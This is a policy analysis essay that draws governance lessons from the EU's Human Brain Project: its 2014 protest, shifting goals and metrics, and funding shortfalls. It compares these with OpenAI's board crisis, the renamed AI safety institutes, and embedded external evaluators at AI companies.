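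| Reviewers who stay on to steer the project | New advisory boards, but no steering committee drawn from the reviewers |

So the protesters won most of the scientific changes they wanted, but not the review they had asked for. Scientific American reported in *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* that the open call moved €8.9 million from project insiders to a general competition. The money, about a tenth of the next grant, was shared among four groups. Some of the leading neuroscientists from the first phase still stayed away, and Frégnac said he and others remained sceptical.

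Power also moved from EPFL to Jülich, the centre that Marquardt headed. Destexhe recalls that the new scientific board, which initially had 12 members, elected Katrin Amunts, a neuroanatomist at Jülich, as its chair. Frégnac describes the change as a transfer of scientific leadership between the two institutions. Nothing suggests that Marquardt ran the mediation for this purpose, and Amunts was already one of the HBP's senior scientists when her colleagues elected her. But the mediation committee had objected strongly to overlapping interests, and it would have been more credible with a chairman whose own institution had nothing to gain.

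The reforms didn't end disputes among the HBP's leaders. Christoph Ebell, who became executive director in 2015, resigned in August 2018. A joint statement by Ebell and EPFL, quoted in BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018), attributed his resignation to new leadership at the university and "differences of opinion on governance". Miryam Naddaf's history of the project, which Redian News reposted, mentions several other changes in senior management between 2016 and 2020. The larger board had made it harder for three people to take over the HBP, but its members still disagreed about the project's purpose.

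### Why the protest worked when leaving had not

A threat to refuse to take part works when refusal would hurt the project more than the people refusing and the project can't easily replace them. The signatories met both conditions. They ran well-funded laboratories that could carry on without the HBP, while the HBP's plans relied on outside scientists to raise about €50 million a year from national funders and to bring their data. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the project's databases empty.

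Giving in also cost little. The HBP opened €8.9 million to competition, less than a fifth of what the Partnering Projects were meant to bring in each year. The three directors lost the most, but by then they no longer had the final say.

The timing also helped the signatories of 2014. They acted together while the HBP still needed them and before the Commission had approved the second phase, so the Commission could still change the terms. The theorists had left before the grant began, when Markram could still find other groups to replace them. At one stage, more than 240 laboratories were due to take part.

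The protest at least made the Commission act sooner. The Commission might have reformed the HBP anyway, since it had already planned a review and the advisory boards had suggested elections before the letter arrived. But Theil points out that the Commission began to mention governance problems only after the letter. Some of the damage the protest threatened still happened. By Naddaf's figures, sources other than the EU contributed about €200 million to the HBP over ten years, well under half of what the Commission had hoped for.

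### The ethics group inside the project

While outsiders were organising their protest, the HBP was already paying its own group to think critically about the project. This group, the Ethics and Society subproject (the HBP's twelfth), studied possible military uses of the research, patient privacy, and consciousness. Its Foresight Lab, at King's College London, wrote reports on where the work might lead, including the *Foresight Report on Future Neuroscience* (2015). The group later issued formal opinions, including one on trust and transparency in AI.

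The group could bring people together. In May 2015, two months after the mediation report, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, which worked within the subproject, helped host a seminar where HBP researchers met outside neuroscientists (*Opening up the Human Brain Project to the neuroscience community*). The seminar helped repair relations, but the group had not been able to prevent the damage done a year earlier.

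The ethics group had no authority over the budget or the choice of directors. After the reforms it was one of twelve subprojects, so it could easily be outvoted even if it had a vote. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*, an article about the HBP, links the change of leadership to public debate and "high-profile interventions" such as Frégnac and Laurent's article, but doesn't credit the ethics group.

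The ethics group was weak because the HBP funded it and could build its platforms without its approval. The quality of the group's work had little to do with it. An AGI laboratory's internal safety team would be in the same position if it could only advise. It would be much stronger if the laboratory needed its approval to start a large training run or release a model.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

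OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a good test of this explanation because the overseers had all the formal power. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

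The board was entitled to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without employees, and the company's models ran on Microsoft's computers. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Many employees had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

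In the disputes at both the HBP and OpenAI, the side that the organisation couldn't replace defeated the side with the votes. The neuroscientists strengthened oversight by forcing the HBP to spread power among more people, while OpenAI's staff and investors weakened it by removing most of the people whose job was to restrain the chief executive. Bargaining power is therefore a good guide to who will win a dispute in an AGI project, but the winner won't necessarily make the project safer.

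It isn't clear that the board was right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. Either way, the directors hurt their own case by barely explaining their decision. The neuroscientists had published their complaints and given the Commission time to respond, so other scientists could decide whether to join them. OpenAI's board told employees almost nothing that might have persuaded them.

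Legal authority can sometimes make up for a lack of bargaining power. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up a plan to end the non-profit's control of the company after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had no labour or computers to withhold, but they could have challenged the plan in court, and OpenAI could not replace them.

### Who could refuse to join a state-run AGI project

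The neuroscientists' most distinctive source of leverage, refusing to contribute data, would be much weaker against an AGI project. The HBP's databases needed measurements that only particular laboratories had. An AI developer can collect much of its training data from the internet, and it can buy or generate more. Academics who disliked an AGI project could criticise it, but their refusal to take part would not leave it without data. The project would most need skilled staff, chips and money.

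| Who might refuse | What they could withhold | In an open European project | In a secret national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the staff | Skills | Strong, since companies would hire them | Weaker, since they could not organise in public |
| Chip and cloud companies | Computing power | Strong | Weak if the government can compel them |
| Partner governments | Money and computing time | Strong | None, unless the project has partners |
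| Legislators | The budget | Moderate, but slow | Limited to the few who know about it |
| Outside scientists | Advice and public support | Moderate | None, since they don't know about it |

In an open project such as EFAI, the founding companies and governments could credibly refuse, because they supply the money and the computing time. The researchers could leave for better-paid jobs. But Europe would still be buying American chips, so the US government could do more to stop the project by restricting exports than all of Europe's scientists could together.

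A public AI safety project would need access to AI companies' most advanced models, much as the HBP needed the laboratories' data. The companies could then do what the signatories threatened to do in 2014, and refuse to take part until they got terms they liked. They might use this to demand a say over which models the project tested or what it published.

A national government has more ways to deal with a refusal. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. The government can also look for another supplier. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

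The open letter was effective mostly because its signatories knew what the HBP planned, could find one another and could publish their names. In a secret project, people who knew enough to object would break the law by doing so publicly, and everyone else would know too little to raise specific objections.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is one example. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. He left alone and was told not to discuss his reasons, and the work went on. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender and giving Japan a chance to accept them. They sent it through official channels, and it didn't reach him before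 the bombing of Hiroshima. Even prompt delivery might have made little difference, because the petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test, and the Army no longer needed the signatories to make the bomb work.

Scientists on an AGI project could lose their bargaining power much earlier, because the system they were building could do part of their work. In OpenAI's research organisation, people already account for only about a quarter of all workdays when those of AI agents are included. A walkout today would be more disruptive than that figure suggests, because people still choose the problems and direct the agents. But it would become less disruptive with each better model, and a walkout that could halt the project in its first year might only slow it down in its fourth.

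Partner governments would keep their bargaining power longer if they supplied money and chips in stages. A country that provides computing time year by year can still refuse in the fourth year, but it loses that option if it hands over its whole share at the start. The HBP's short grants gave the Commission this kind of control, and the neuroscientists used the gap between two grants. A secret project could keep some of this protection if at least one partner had its own technical experts with full access and could switch off its share of the chips without asking the others.

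## How the goal changed and the measures of success changed with it

The HBP had to restate its aims for every new grant, so there is a dated record of its official goals. Between the first proposal in 2010 and the closing brochure in 2023, the goal changed from a simulated human brain to an online research platform. The measures of success changed too, and by the end the HBP could report that it had beaten most of its targets, although nobody had simulated a human brain.

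### From a simulated brain to a platform

In an early Flagship proposal from October 2010, the planners of the Human Brain Project said their main goal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". They meant to solve all the technological problems of simulating it down to the level of molecules, starting with rats and mice and working up through cats and monkeys. They planned to test the models by comparing their behavior with the results of laboratory experiments. Eventually, robots controlled by the models would take the same tests of memory and intelligence as animals and people. These tests were meant to measure whether the models worked like brains, though the planners set no pass mark.

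By 2012 the consortium had shifted the emphasis. According to a summary from that year, reprinted in the closing brochure *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the Human Brain Project (HBP) would "lay the technical foundations" for a new, computer-based kind of brain research. The grant proposal still mentioned emulating the brain's capabilities, but only as something to do "ultimately".

The Commission and the consortium then negotiated the contract. Frégnac recalls that the result was quite different from the winning bid. It gave more weight to databases and supercomputing, and put information technology ahead of basic brain science. He thinks the consortium was most likely accommodating the Commission's computing directorate.

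The HBP soon limited primate research, though not all of its scientific directors agreed. Frégnac suspects that it wanted to reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments. It dropped the monkeys from the 2010 plan and concentrated on rodents, which left a much wider gap between the animals it studied and the human brain it hoped to model. The HBP relaxed the rule in its later years. The medical results it advertised in 2023 included a visual implant that Dutch researchers had tested in monkeys before trying it in blind people.

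According to CORDIS, the project was meant to use its first grant to build early versions of the six platforms, develop a community of users, and run pilot projects to show that the platforms were useful to science. Meanwhile, the Commission's staff still expected a model of the human brain by 2023.

Outside experts reviewed the HBP about a year after it started. The HBP then adjusted its objectives to stress infrastructure, and the Commission endorsed infrastructure as the primary goal for the next phase (Amunts and colleagues, 2016). The 2015 mediators agreed with this direction. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), they backed the HBP's work on organising brain data but found the project "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole human brain and about likely health benefits.

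The old goal still appeared in the project's documents. In September 2015 the Human Brain Project (2015) showed its funders one slide about moving from platforms to a research infrastructure and another that listed a "working simulation of the brain". The Framework Partnership Agreement of that year promised high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *HBP FPA*. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official summary of the 2016–2018 phase, kept the aim of emulating the brain's computational capabilities.

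In its call for the last phase, which began in 2020, the Commission wanted the consortium to concentrate on what was essential for useful results in neuroscience, medicine and computing (CORDIS, *HBP FET Flagship core project*). Paweł Świeboda, the HBP's new director general, explained that the research would converge on higher brain functions such as consciousness while the HBP built EBRAINS (Science|Business, *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase*, 2020). CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists seven objectives for the phase, starting with EBRAINS and then a human brain atlas. None of them was to simulate a human brain, and the closest was to increase the project's capacity for modelling activity across the brain's network.

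In a paper written as it ended, HBP scientists rejected the project's original idea. Frégnac quotes their conclusion that nobody could build a complete copy of the brain, and that such a copy would have no obvious practical use.

| Date | Stated goal | How the HBP would judge success |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Pave the way to simulating the complete human brain | Compare models with laboratory data, and robots with animals and people |
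| 2013 | Build six computing platforms; emulate the brain "ultimately" | First versions of the platforms, pilot projects, a community of users |
| 2015 | Turn the platforms into a European research infrastructure; a working simulation still listed | Papers, workshops, sign-ups, progress on each platform |
| 2020 | EBRAINS first, then an atlas and better models | Fifteen KPIs, many of them about the use of EBRAINS |
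| 2023 | A shared digital infrastructure, now delivered; a full replica rejected | Users, institutions, datasets, papers, patents |

### The case that the goal never changed

The best defence of the HBP is that it fulfilled its contract. The grant text put a shared computing infrastructure first from the beginning, and the HBP delivered one. The promises with target dates came from Markram's 2009 talk and a Commission staff document. Scientists who joined to build databases can fairly object when critics hold them to a conference talk their director gave four years before the project began. On this view, much of the drift was a gap between the publicity and the contract that had existed from the start.

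Frégnac partly explains the gap. A flagship project's slogans have to excite the public, and it helps if they are open to several interpretations, because administrators can then hide behind that ambiguity if the project misses its goals.

The defence works for the grant proposal but not for all of the HBP's documents. The framework agreement, which was a contract rather than publicity, included the high-fidelity human brain. The closing brochure contradicts itself about what the project was for. It quotes the HBP's 2012 goal and announces that the HBP "has delivered", but a few pages later it describes large-scale, detailed brain simulation as "the original aim", one that still required more powerful supercomputers.

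Infrastructure is also hard to treat as the settled aim, because the HBP's main grant could not fully pay for it. In 2016, three years after the project started, Amunts and her co-authors confirmed infrastructure as the primary objective, but added that the Core Project was not designed or funded to deliver a large-scale operational facility on its own. They were counting on member countries to contribute the rest.

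### What EBRAINS does

EBRAINS launched in 2019. Scientists can search its Knowledge Graph, a catalogue that describes datasets, models and software. Curators check each description so that data from different laboratories carry the same labels. Scientists can then locate the data in a three-dimensional atlas that maps more than 200 areas of the human brain, use the data in a model, and run the model on a supercomputer. The simulators include NEST, which handles large networks of individual neurons, and The Virtual Brain, which works with the average activity of whole regions and is the basis of the epilepsy models.

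Hospitals use a separate part of the system. Each keeps its patients' records on its own computers and shares only pre-analysed results that nobody can trace to an individual. Sixty hospitals had installed this software by the end of the project.

People outside the HBP find EBRAINS useful. In September 2023 it had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions, almost ten times the number of institutions that had built it. About a quarter of the users had also contributed data, according to CORDIS. The HBP's rat brain atlas had more than 30,000 downloads.

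In 2015 the HBP hoped to have a place on the roadmap of the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI) by 2018. The roadmap lists the facilities that European governments consider priorities. EBRAINS joined it in 2021, three years later than the project had hoped.

### How the measures followed the goal

In its 2015 slides, the HBP reported 101 publications after 18 months and more than 600 people signed up to its online workspace. These numbers measured how active the project was. The list of achievements did not include the comparison of models with brains that the planners had proposed in 2010.

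The 15 KPIs that the project reported at the end tracked its performance and the use of EBRAINS. According to Pipa and colleagues, the HBP exceeded its targets on nine of them and did particularly well on the number of institutions that used EBRAINS and the number that supplied it with data and models. It met or fell short of the other six targets.

User numbers are a sensible measure for an infrastructure, since a platform with no users has failed, but they are a poor measure of whether anyone understands the brain better. A student who comes back to look at a map and a surgeon who uses a patient's brain model to plan an operation each count as one user. By 2023 the HBP could have met its EBRAINS targets even if it had built a model that behaved nothing like a brain, a result that would have failed its own test in 2010.

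Totals can flatter a project as well. The closing brochure shows publications rising in every phase, but the phases were not equally long:

| Phase | Length | Publications | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | 2.5 years | 370 | 148 |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | 2 years | 704 | 352 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | 2 years | 837 | 419 |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | 3.5 years | 1,209 | 345 |

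The yearly rate fell by about a sixth in the last phase, possibly because of the pandemic or the work of getting EBRAINS ready. The fall is no disgrace, but the brochure would give a reader the impression that the rate rose.

Frégnac asks what fraction of Europe's neuroscience data had reached the HBP's databases. This is a better measure than the number of datasets because it can fall if laboratories produce new data faster than the curators can process it, whereas the number of datasets falls only if someone deletes them. He also thinks the KPIs suited industrial projects better than exploratory research, where publishing a result usually takes years.

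### Two verdicts on the same ten years

An expert panel assessed the HBP very favourably for the Commission in 2024. Pipa and colleagues concluded that the project had transformed several fields of research. EBRAINS welcomed the findings in its *Independent expert report*, where Katrin Amunts, the HBP's former scientific director, was glad to see the project's success "recognised from the outside".

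The panel was less independent of the project than this suggests. The head of the Commission department that had funded the HBP wrote the foreword, and the panel took its main figures on EBRAINS users from the HBP's closing brochure. Even so, the five experts described the work on brain-inspired AI as fragmented, with little direct effect on the applications that the HBP had foreseen and few results built into EBRAINS. In robotics, they thought the consortium had not managed to form an overall strategy, and they couldn't see clearly how the work related to EBRAINS. They also wrote that linking the microscopic scale to behaviour, which had been the goal in 2010, was still at an early stage.

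Frégnac complained that the HBP had "renormalized" many of its objectives along the way and that the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases. As a result, nobody tracked the project against the same criteria from start to finish. He had taken part in the first phase but had not used the platforms, so he is a more reliable source on the changing goals than on EBRAINS.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Pipa and colleagues judged what the HBP had achieved as an infrastructure project, while Frégnac judged it against its original scientific ambition. The panel also gave credit for unplanned results. The proposal didn't mention AI, and the models of individual epilepsy patients, perhaps the HBP's best work, were an unforeseen result of its simulation research. A strict comparison with the 2010 goals would have missed them. A fair evaluator would report on the original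 goals first and then on the unplanned results, so that unexpected successes don't hide missed goals.

### Correction and displacement

A goal can change for good reasons. In a correction, people learn something that makes the old goal look wrong or impossible, and they announce that they are replacing it and why. In a displacement, something easier to deliver or fund replaces what people wanted, usually without an announcement. A practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the organisation keeps reporting results on the old measure for a while, which is easy after an honest correction but embarrassing after a displacement.

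| Change | What had people learned? | Did they announce it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing in the contract, 2012–13 | Nothing new about the brain | Not as a change of goal | Mostly displacement |
| Limits on primate research | Nothing scientific; the pressure was political and ethical | No clear public account | Displacement |
| Infrastructure first, 2015–16 | Reviewers and mediators had found the simulation too ambitious | Yes, but the old goal stayed on the slides | Correction, left unfinished |
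| Data services ahead of bigger supercomputers, after 2016 | Pilot machines had shown what scientists needed | Yes | Correction |
| Seven new objectives, 2020 | Seven years had produced no whole-brain model | They announced EBRAINS, but not the end of the simulation | Mixed |
| A full replica rejected, 2023 | Ten years of experience | Yes, but as a point about terminology | Correction, too late to matter |

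The clearest correction was in computing. In 2010 the planners expected to need machines at least a thousand times more powerful than the best then available. In 2016 the HBP gave its scientists access to two pilot systems and found that the scientists mostly needed somewhere to store and share data, connected to computers they could use interactively. Five supercomputing centres then worked together to provide this. The number of neuroscience projects with supercomputer time grew from a handful to about a hundred.

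The limits on primate research are harder to classify, because sparing animals is a respectable reason to give up an experiment. They still count as a displacement because the HBP gave up the experiments but kept the goal that depended on them. If its directors thought the research was wrong or politically impossible, they should have told the Commission how giving it up would affect the model of the human brain. Yet in 2014 the Commission was still publishing a date for the model.

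After the mediation, the HBP moved from detailed models of cells towards brain imaging and models of whole regions. Pipa and colleagues present this as a scientific improvement, since different mechanisms operate at different scales and researchers have to connect them. Frégnac attributes the shift to the change of leadership and doubts that the HBP's view of the brain fundamentally changed. Both accounts may be true, since the new leaders came from brain imaging and believed in it, just as Markram had believed in detailed models of cells.

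The HBP also had little to gain from openly correcting its goal. It had to win a new grant about every two years, and admitting in a proposal that it no longer thought the goal was possible would have been risky. Reviewers who had followed the project from the start could have made that admission safer by asking for it.

### The renamed safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said its work "won't change". The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

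He was mostly right about the technical work. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which is not a typical security topic. That December it published trends from its own tests going back to 2023. It had kept the same measures after changing its name, while the HBP did not keep the same measures over its ten years, even though its name stayed the same.

But the institute's original plans had included work on biased outputs and discrimination, and the government dropped it without claiming that AI had become fairer. This was an openly announced political decision of a kind a government is entitled to make, and it fits neither of the definitions above. Voters could at least see what the government had dropped and object.

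The change in the United States went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained about regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such regulation would no longer hold innovators back. The center still tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome for American companies.

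An institute that must both protect an industry's interests and test its products may find it awkward to publish bad news about those products. The change will have done limited harm if the center keeps testing American models as strictly as Chinese ones and publishes both sets of results. If it publishes mainly the foreign results, that will be displacement, which an outsider could detect by counting the reports.

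A public AI safety project would face the same pressure at every change of government. The British case suggests that a project's name and priorities are easy to change, but that a series of test results is more likely to last because a gap in it would be visible.

### OpenAI's mission and legal form

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter defined its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and created a company that could accept investment. They capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

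In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The change removed the caps on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares.

The non-profit also changed its mission statement more quietly, in its tax returns. The return for 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity" without a need for financial return. The return for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the clause about money. The new wording is close to the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which never contained "safely" either, although critics treated the change as significant. As with the HBP, how much the goal appears to have changed depends on which earlier document is used for comparison.

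OpenAI's decision to raise money passes the test for a correction fairly well. It had learned that frontier AI was far more expensive than its founders expected, said so publicly, and changed its corporate structure to pay for it. Removing the caps on investors' returns is harder to defend on these grounds, because the cost of computing doesn't show that investors need unlimited returns. OpenAI argued that a simpler structure would attract more capital. That is a reason of convenience, although OpenAI would have had no frontier models to make safe if it couldn't raise enough.

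OpenAI also changed a measure. In April 2025 it announced that it had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its safety framework, and that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a release would not be evidence that OpenAI's own model is less dangerous. Adjusting the requirements in response would therefore be displacement, because OpenAI would be basing them on what the market allows instead of on what safety requires.

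Nobody has defined what it would mean for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and the phrase is at least as vague as "understanding the brain". A company with this mission can always cite the number of people using its products as evidence of success, as the HBP did with EBRAINS. A public AGI laboratory with an equally vague mission would be tempted to do the same, and its ministers would probably encourage it.

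### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic gave six people from METR access much like that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI then gave access to four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

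The embedded evaluators are a clear improvement on the HBP's reviewers, whose names the Commission kept secret and who saw the project mainly at reviews. The evaluators work under their organisations' names and can watch decisions being made, so they should find it much easier to notice that a company has quietly stopped running a test.

Voluntary testing agreements do not automatically provide a consistent measure, because a company could narrow the scope when it renews one. The tests also have to change as models improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of cases on the current test and 10 per cent on a harder replacement, and its successor misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases on the harder test. Anyone who compares only the first published figure for each model will see a rise from 2 to 5 per cent, although the rate on the harder test fell from 10 to 5 per cent. Switching to an easier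 test could cause the more dangerous mistake of thinking that behaviour has improved when it has got worse. Evaluators can guard against both mistakes by running the old and new tests on at least one model whenever the test changes, and publishing both results. Statisticians do much the same when they update the basket of goods in a price index.

Keeping the same evaluators for years is also risky, because people who work alongside a company's staff may come to see things the way the staff do. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and American bank regulators usually move the examiner in charge after about five years for this reason. It was therefore reasonable for the Commission to bring in new reviewers for the HBP, but it was a mistake to change the criteria at the same time. A public AGI project could rotate its evaluators safely if each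 new team had to start with the previous team's tests.

Evaluators who look for dangerous behaviour may not notice a change of purpose. METR could find all of a laboratory's models safe while the laboratory gave up basic research to build products for its corporate partners. EFAI has several competing aims, so somebody would also have to check each year how much staff and computing time went to each. The founding governments could write that check into the agreement before operations start in 2027, and have the evaluators publish the results without first sending them through the ministries that fund the project.

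## How money and membership terms shaped the work

The HBP revised its goals from one grant to the next, and it always had less money than planned. Its backers announced €1 billion in 2013, but the project had received €607 million by 2023. Published accounts differ on how much of that came from the EU.

### What became of the billion

The confusion over the EU's share of the funding dates from the award. Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, announced in *Human Brain Project funded by the EC as flagship project* that the Commission would pay the full €1 billion from its own research programmes. IRB Barcelona, a biomedical institute in the same consortium, correctly put the EU's contribution at €500 million, as the Commission only ever meant to pay about half. When the Commission signed the framework agreement in 2015, it described the €1 billion as an estimate that included money from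 universities, companies and national governments.

Of the Human Brain Project's final total of €607 million, €406 million came from the EU, as Scientific American correctly reports. Pipa and colleagues are wrong to call all of it EU funding. The project's closing summary, *Spotlights on major achievements*, notes that the €607 million includes partner contributions. The European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit* gives the same total and EU share.

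The grants the Commission signed add up to the same sum. JPND, a European research programme on neurodegenerative disease, lists the first grant. The later ones appear in Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission* and Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) and *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020).

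| Grant | Period | EU money | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up | October 2013 to March 2016 | €54 million | €22 million |
| First two-year grant | April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million | €45 million |
| Second two-year grant | April 2018 to March 2020 | €88 million | €44 million |
| Final grant | April 2020 to September 2023 | €150 million | €43 million |
| Separate computing project | From January 2018 | €25 million | – |

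The other funders therefore contributed €201 million, about 40 per cent of their planned half. The EU paid about 81 per cent of its half. Roughly three quarters of the €393 million shortfall was money that the Commission had hoped to get from others.

Some of the €201 million may not have been cash. The Commission expected the HBP's members to contribute in kind, for example by giving the project access to their equipment. About €25 million is easy to trace, because the computing project cost €50 million and the EU paid half. The HBP's brochure doesn't break down the rest.

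EU funding was steady after the ramp-up. The Commission never made a large cut when it renewed a grant, even after the 2014 revolt. The short grants still did harm because they created uncertainty, paperwork and short-term jobs.

### Why the partners' half was so fragile

The Commission had no power to make national governments pay for half of a Flagship, so it relied on Partnering Projects. *Human Brain Project Partnering Projects Meeting* (Lorents, Colin and colleagues, 2023) describes how a research team that already had funding could join the HBP. The team applied, HBP experts reviewed the application, and the HBP's scientific board accepted or rejected it. Accepted teams could use the HBP's platforms and add their own data and tools.

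A Partnering Project needed a willing scientist, a willing funder and the HBP's approval. The 2014 boycott threatened the supply of willing scientists. If the best laboratories had refused to apply, national agencies would have had fewer good proposals to fund, even where their governments supported the HBP.

The scientists also had a financial reason to refuse. They feared that the partnering scheme would tie up a large part of their countries' neuroscience budgets, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014).

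By the end, the HBP had 76 Partnering Projects. About a third came out of two voucher calls that the HBP ran itself. Others won money in three small joint calls by national agencies. In 2017 the agencies set aside about €16 million for both Flagships together, according to FLAG-ERA's *Statistics on Submissions and Outcome of Evaluation 1st Step* (2017). If the HBP had received all of that, and the same amount in each of the other two calls, it would have had €48 million, less than a tenth of the half of its budget that it needed from partners. In the 2017 call, 17 countries offered money for graphene research and only 13 for brain research. Germany, whose Jülich centre was by then leading the HBP's science, paid only for graphene.

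The boycott can't explain most of the shortfall, because the Graphene Flagship faced no boycott and the agencies still offered only €16 million for the two Flagships. A deeper flaw was that the scheme recruited teams that already had money, so a new partner could make the Flagship look bigger without paying for any new research.

By 2017 the Commission itself was unsure about the scheme. In slides for national funders, included in FLAG-ERA's *EC Interim Evaluation Recommendations* (2017), it asked what the partnering model should be in future and listed an EU-only programme among the options. In 2019 it abandoned six new Flagships it had begun to prepare.

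EFAI has a better starting position, because its private partners committed €800 million before the launch. The computing time promised by governments is less certain. A country could meet its promise by reassigning time on a supercomputer that its scientists already use, which would leave them with less and add no computing time overall.

### Short grants and short contracts

The HBP faced no competition when a grant came up for renewal because the Commission invited only the existing partners to apply, as the call text on CORDIS shows. The partners still had to write a new plan each time and wait for a decision.

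Grants could come late. The Commission paid the first two-year grant retroactively from April 2016. According to CORDIS's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 2*, the Commission signed the second on 3 May 2018, a month after the work had started. A large university can cover a month's salaries while it waits more easily than a small company can.

National employment rules made the problem worse. Frégnac writes that French universities and the national research agency CNRS limited postdoctoral researchers on the project to two years because they feared a 2012 law would oblige them to offer permanent jobs. He says HBP contracts were on average shorter than those in ordinary research grants, even though the programme was promoted mainly as a ten-year effort.

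Suppose a job lasts ten years and each newcomer needs six months to become fully productive. One person would spend six months below full productivity, while five people on successive two-year contracts would spend a total of two and a half years, a quarter of the decade. Frégnac suggests that institutions in different countries could have taken turns employing the same researcher. That might have satisfied the law, but the researcher would have had to change employer, and perhaps pension scheme, every two years.

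Frégnac is also the source for the HBP's administrative costs. The planners first put them at 7 to 8 per cent of the budget, or €70 to 80 million if the project received the full €1 billion. They planned to spend the same amount on theoretical neuroscience. The estimate is consistent with the 52 administrative posts that the HBP filled at the start, since it would pay for that many posts over ten years at about €135,000 to €154,000 a year each, a plausible cost for senior staff. But Frégnac was a critic of the project, and he concedes that the real spending is impossible to reconstruct.

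Spending 7 or 8 per cent on management isn't outrageous for a project with more than a hundred partners. An earlier EU research programme let consortia spend up to 7 per cent of their EU money on it. Frégnac's stronger complaint is that the HBP hired its administrators before it had settled its science. Each partner institution also took a share for overheads. In the later phases, EU rules set this at a flat 25 per cent on top of most direct costs, so up to a fifth of a grant paid for buildings, electricity and general administration. Ordinary EU grants carried the same charge.

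An AGI laboratory on two-year grants would suffer more from short contracts than the HBP did. A neuroscientist whose contract ended usually looked for another university post at a similar salary, but an AI engineer could move to a company for several times the pay and would have little reason to wait for the Commission to sign the next grant.

### A coordinator outside the EU

Switzerland was an associated country when the HBP began, meaning it paid into the EU's research budget and its universities could win grants on the same terms as EU universities. In February 2014 Swiss voters approved limits on immigration, including from the EU, and the EU suspended talks on Switzerland's place in its next research programme. That September, the European Commission noted that Switzerland, where the HBP's coordinator was based, was now a third country and that an agreement to cover the Flagships was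 still being prepared.

Within five months of the HBP's start, a vote on immigration had put the status of its coordinator, EPFL, in doubt. The agreement came in time, and EPFL kept its role. EBRAINS, by then a non-profit association in Brussels, later took over the coordination.

CFG's blueprint for an AI laboratory would run a similar risk, because it relies on partners such as Switzerland, the UK and Canada. EFAI avoids this by having only EU members, but it gives up the contributions of Switzerland and the UK, which have some of the best AI researchers in Europe. CERN had similar trouble in 2024, when it ended its cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine and about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes lost their access. CERN publishes the knowledge that departing physicists take home, but a country that left an AGI project might take a copy of the model, so the project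 would need to decide in advance what a departing member may keep.

### Paying for EBRAINS after 2023

An online platform needs money for as long as people use it, but the HBP had no successor grant ready for its platform, EBRAINS. In March 2023, six months before the project ended, the Commission refused an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. Frégnac mentions an unsuccessful bid, apparently this one, that asked for several dozen administrative posts. He saw the request as a repeat of the HBP's old mistake, made partly by the same people.

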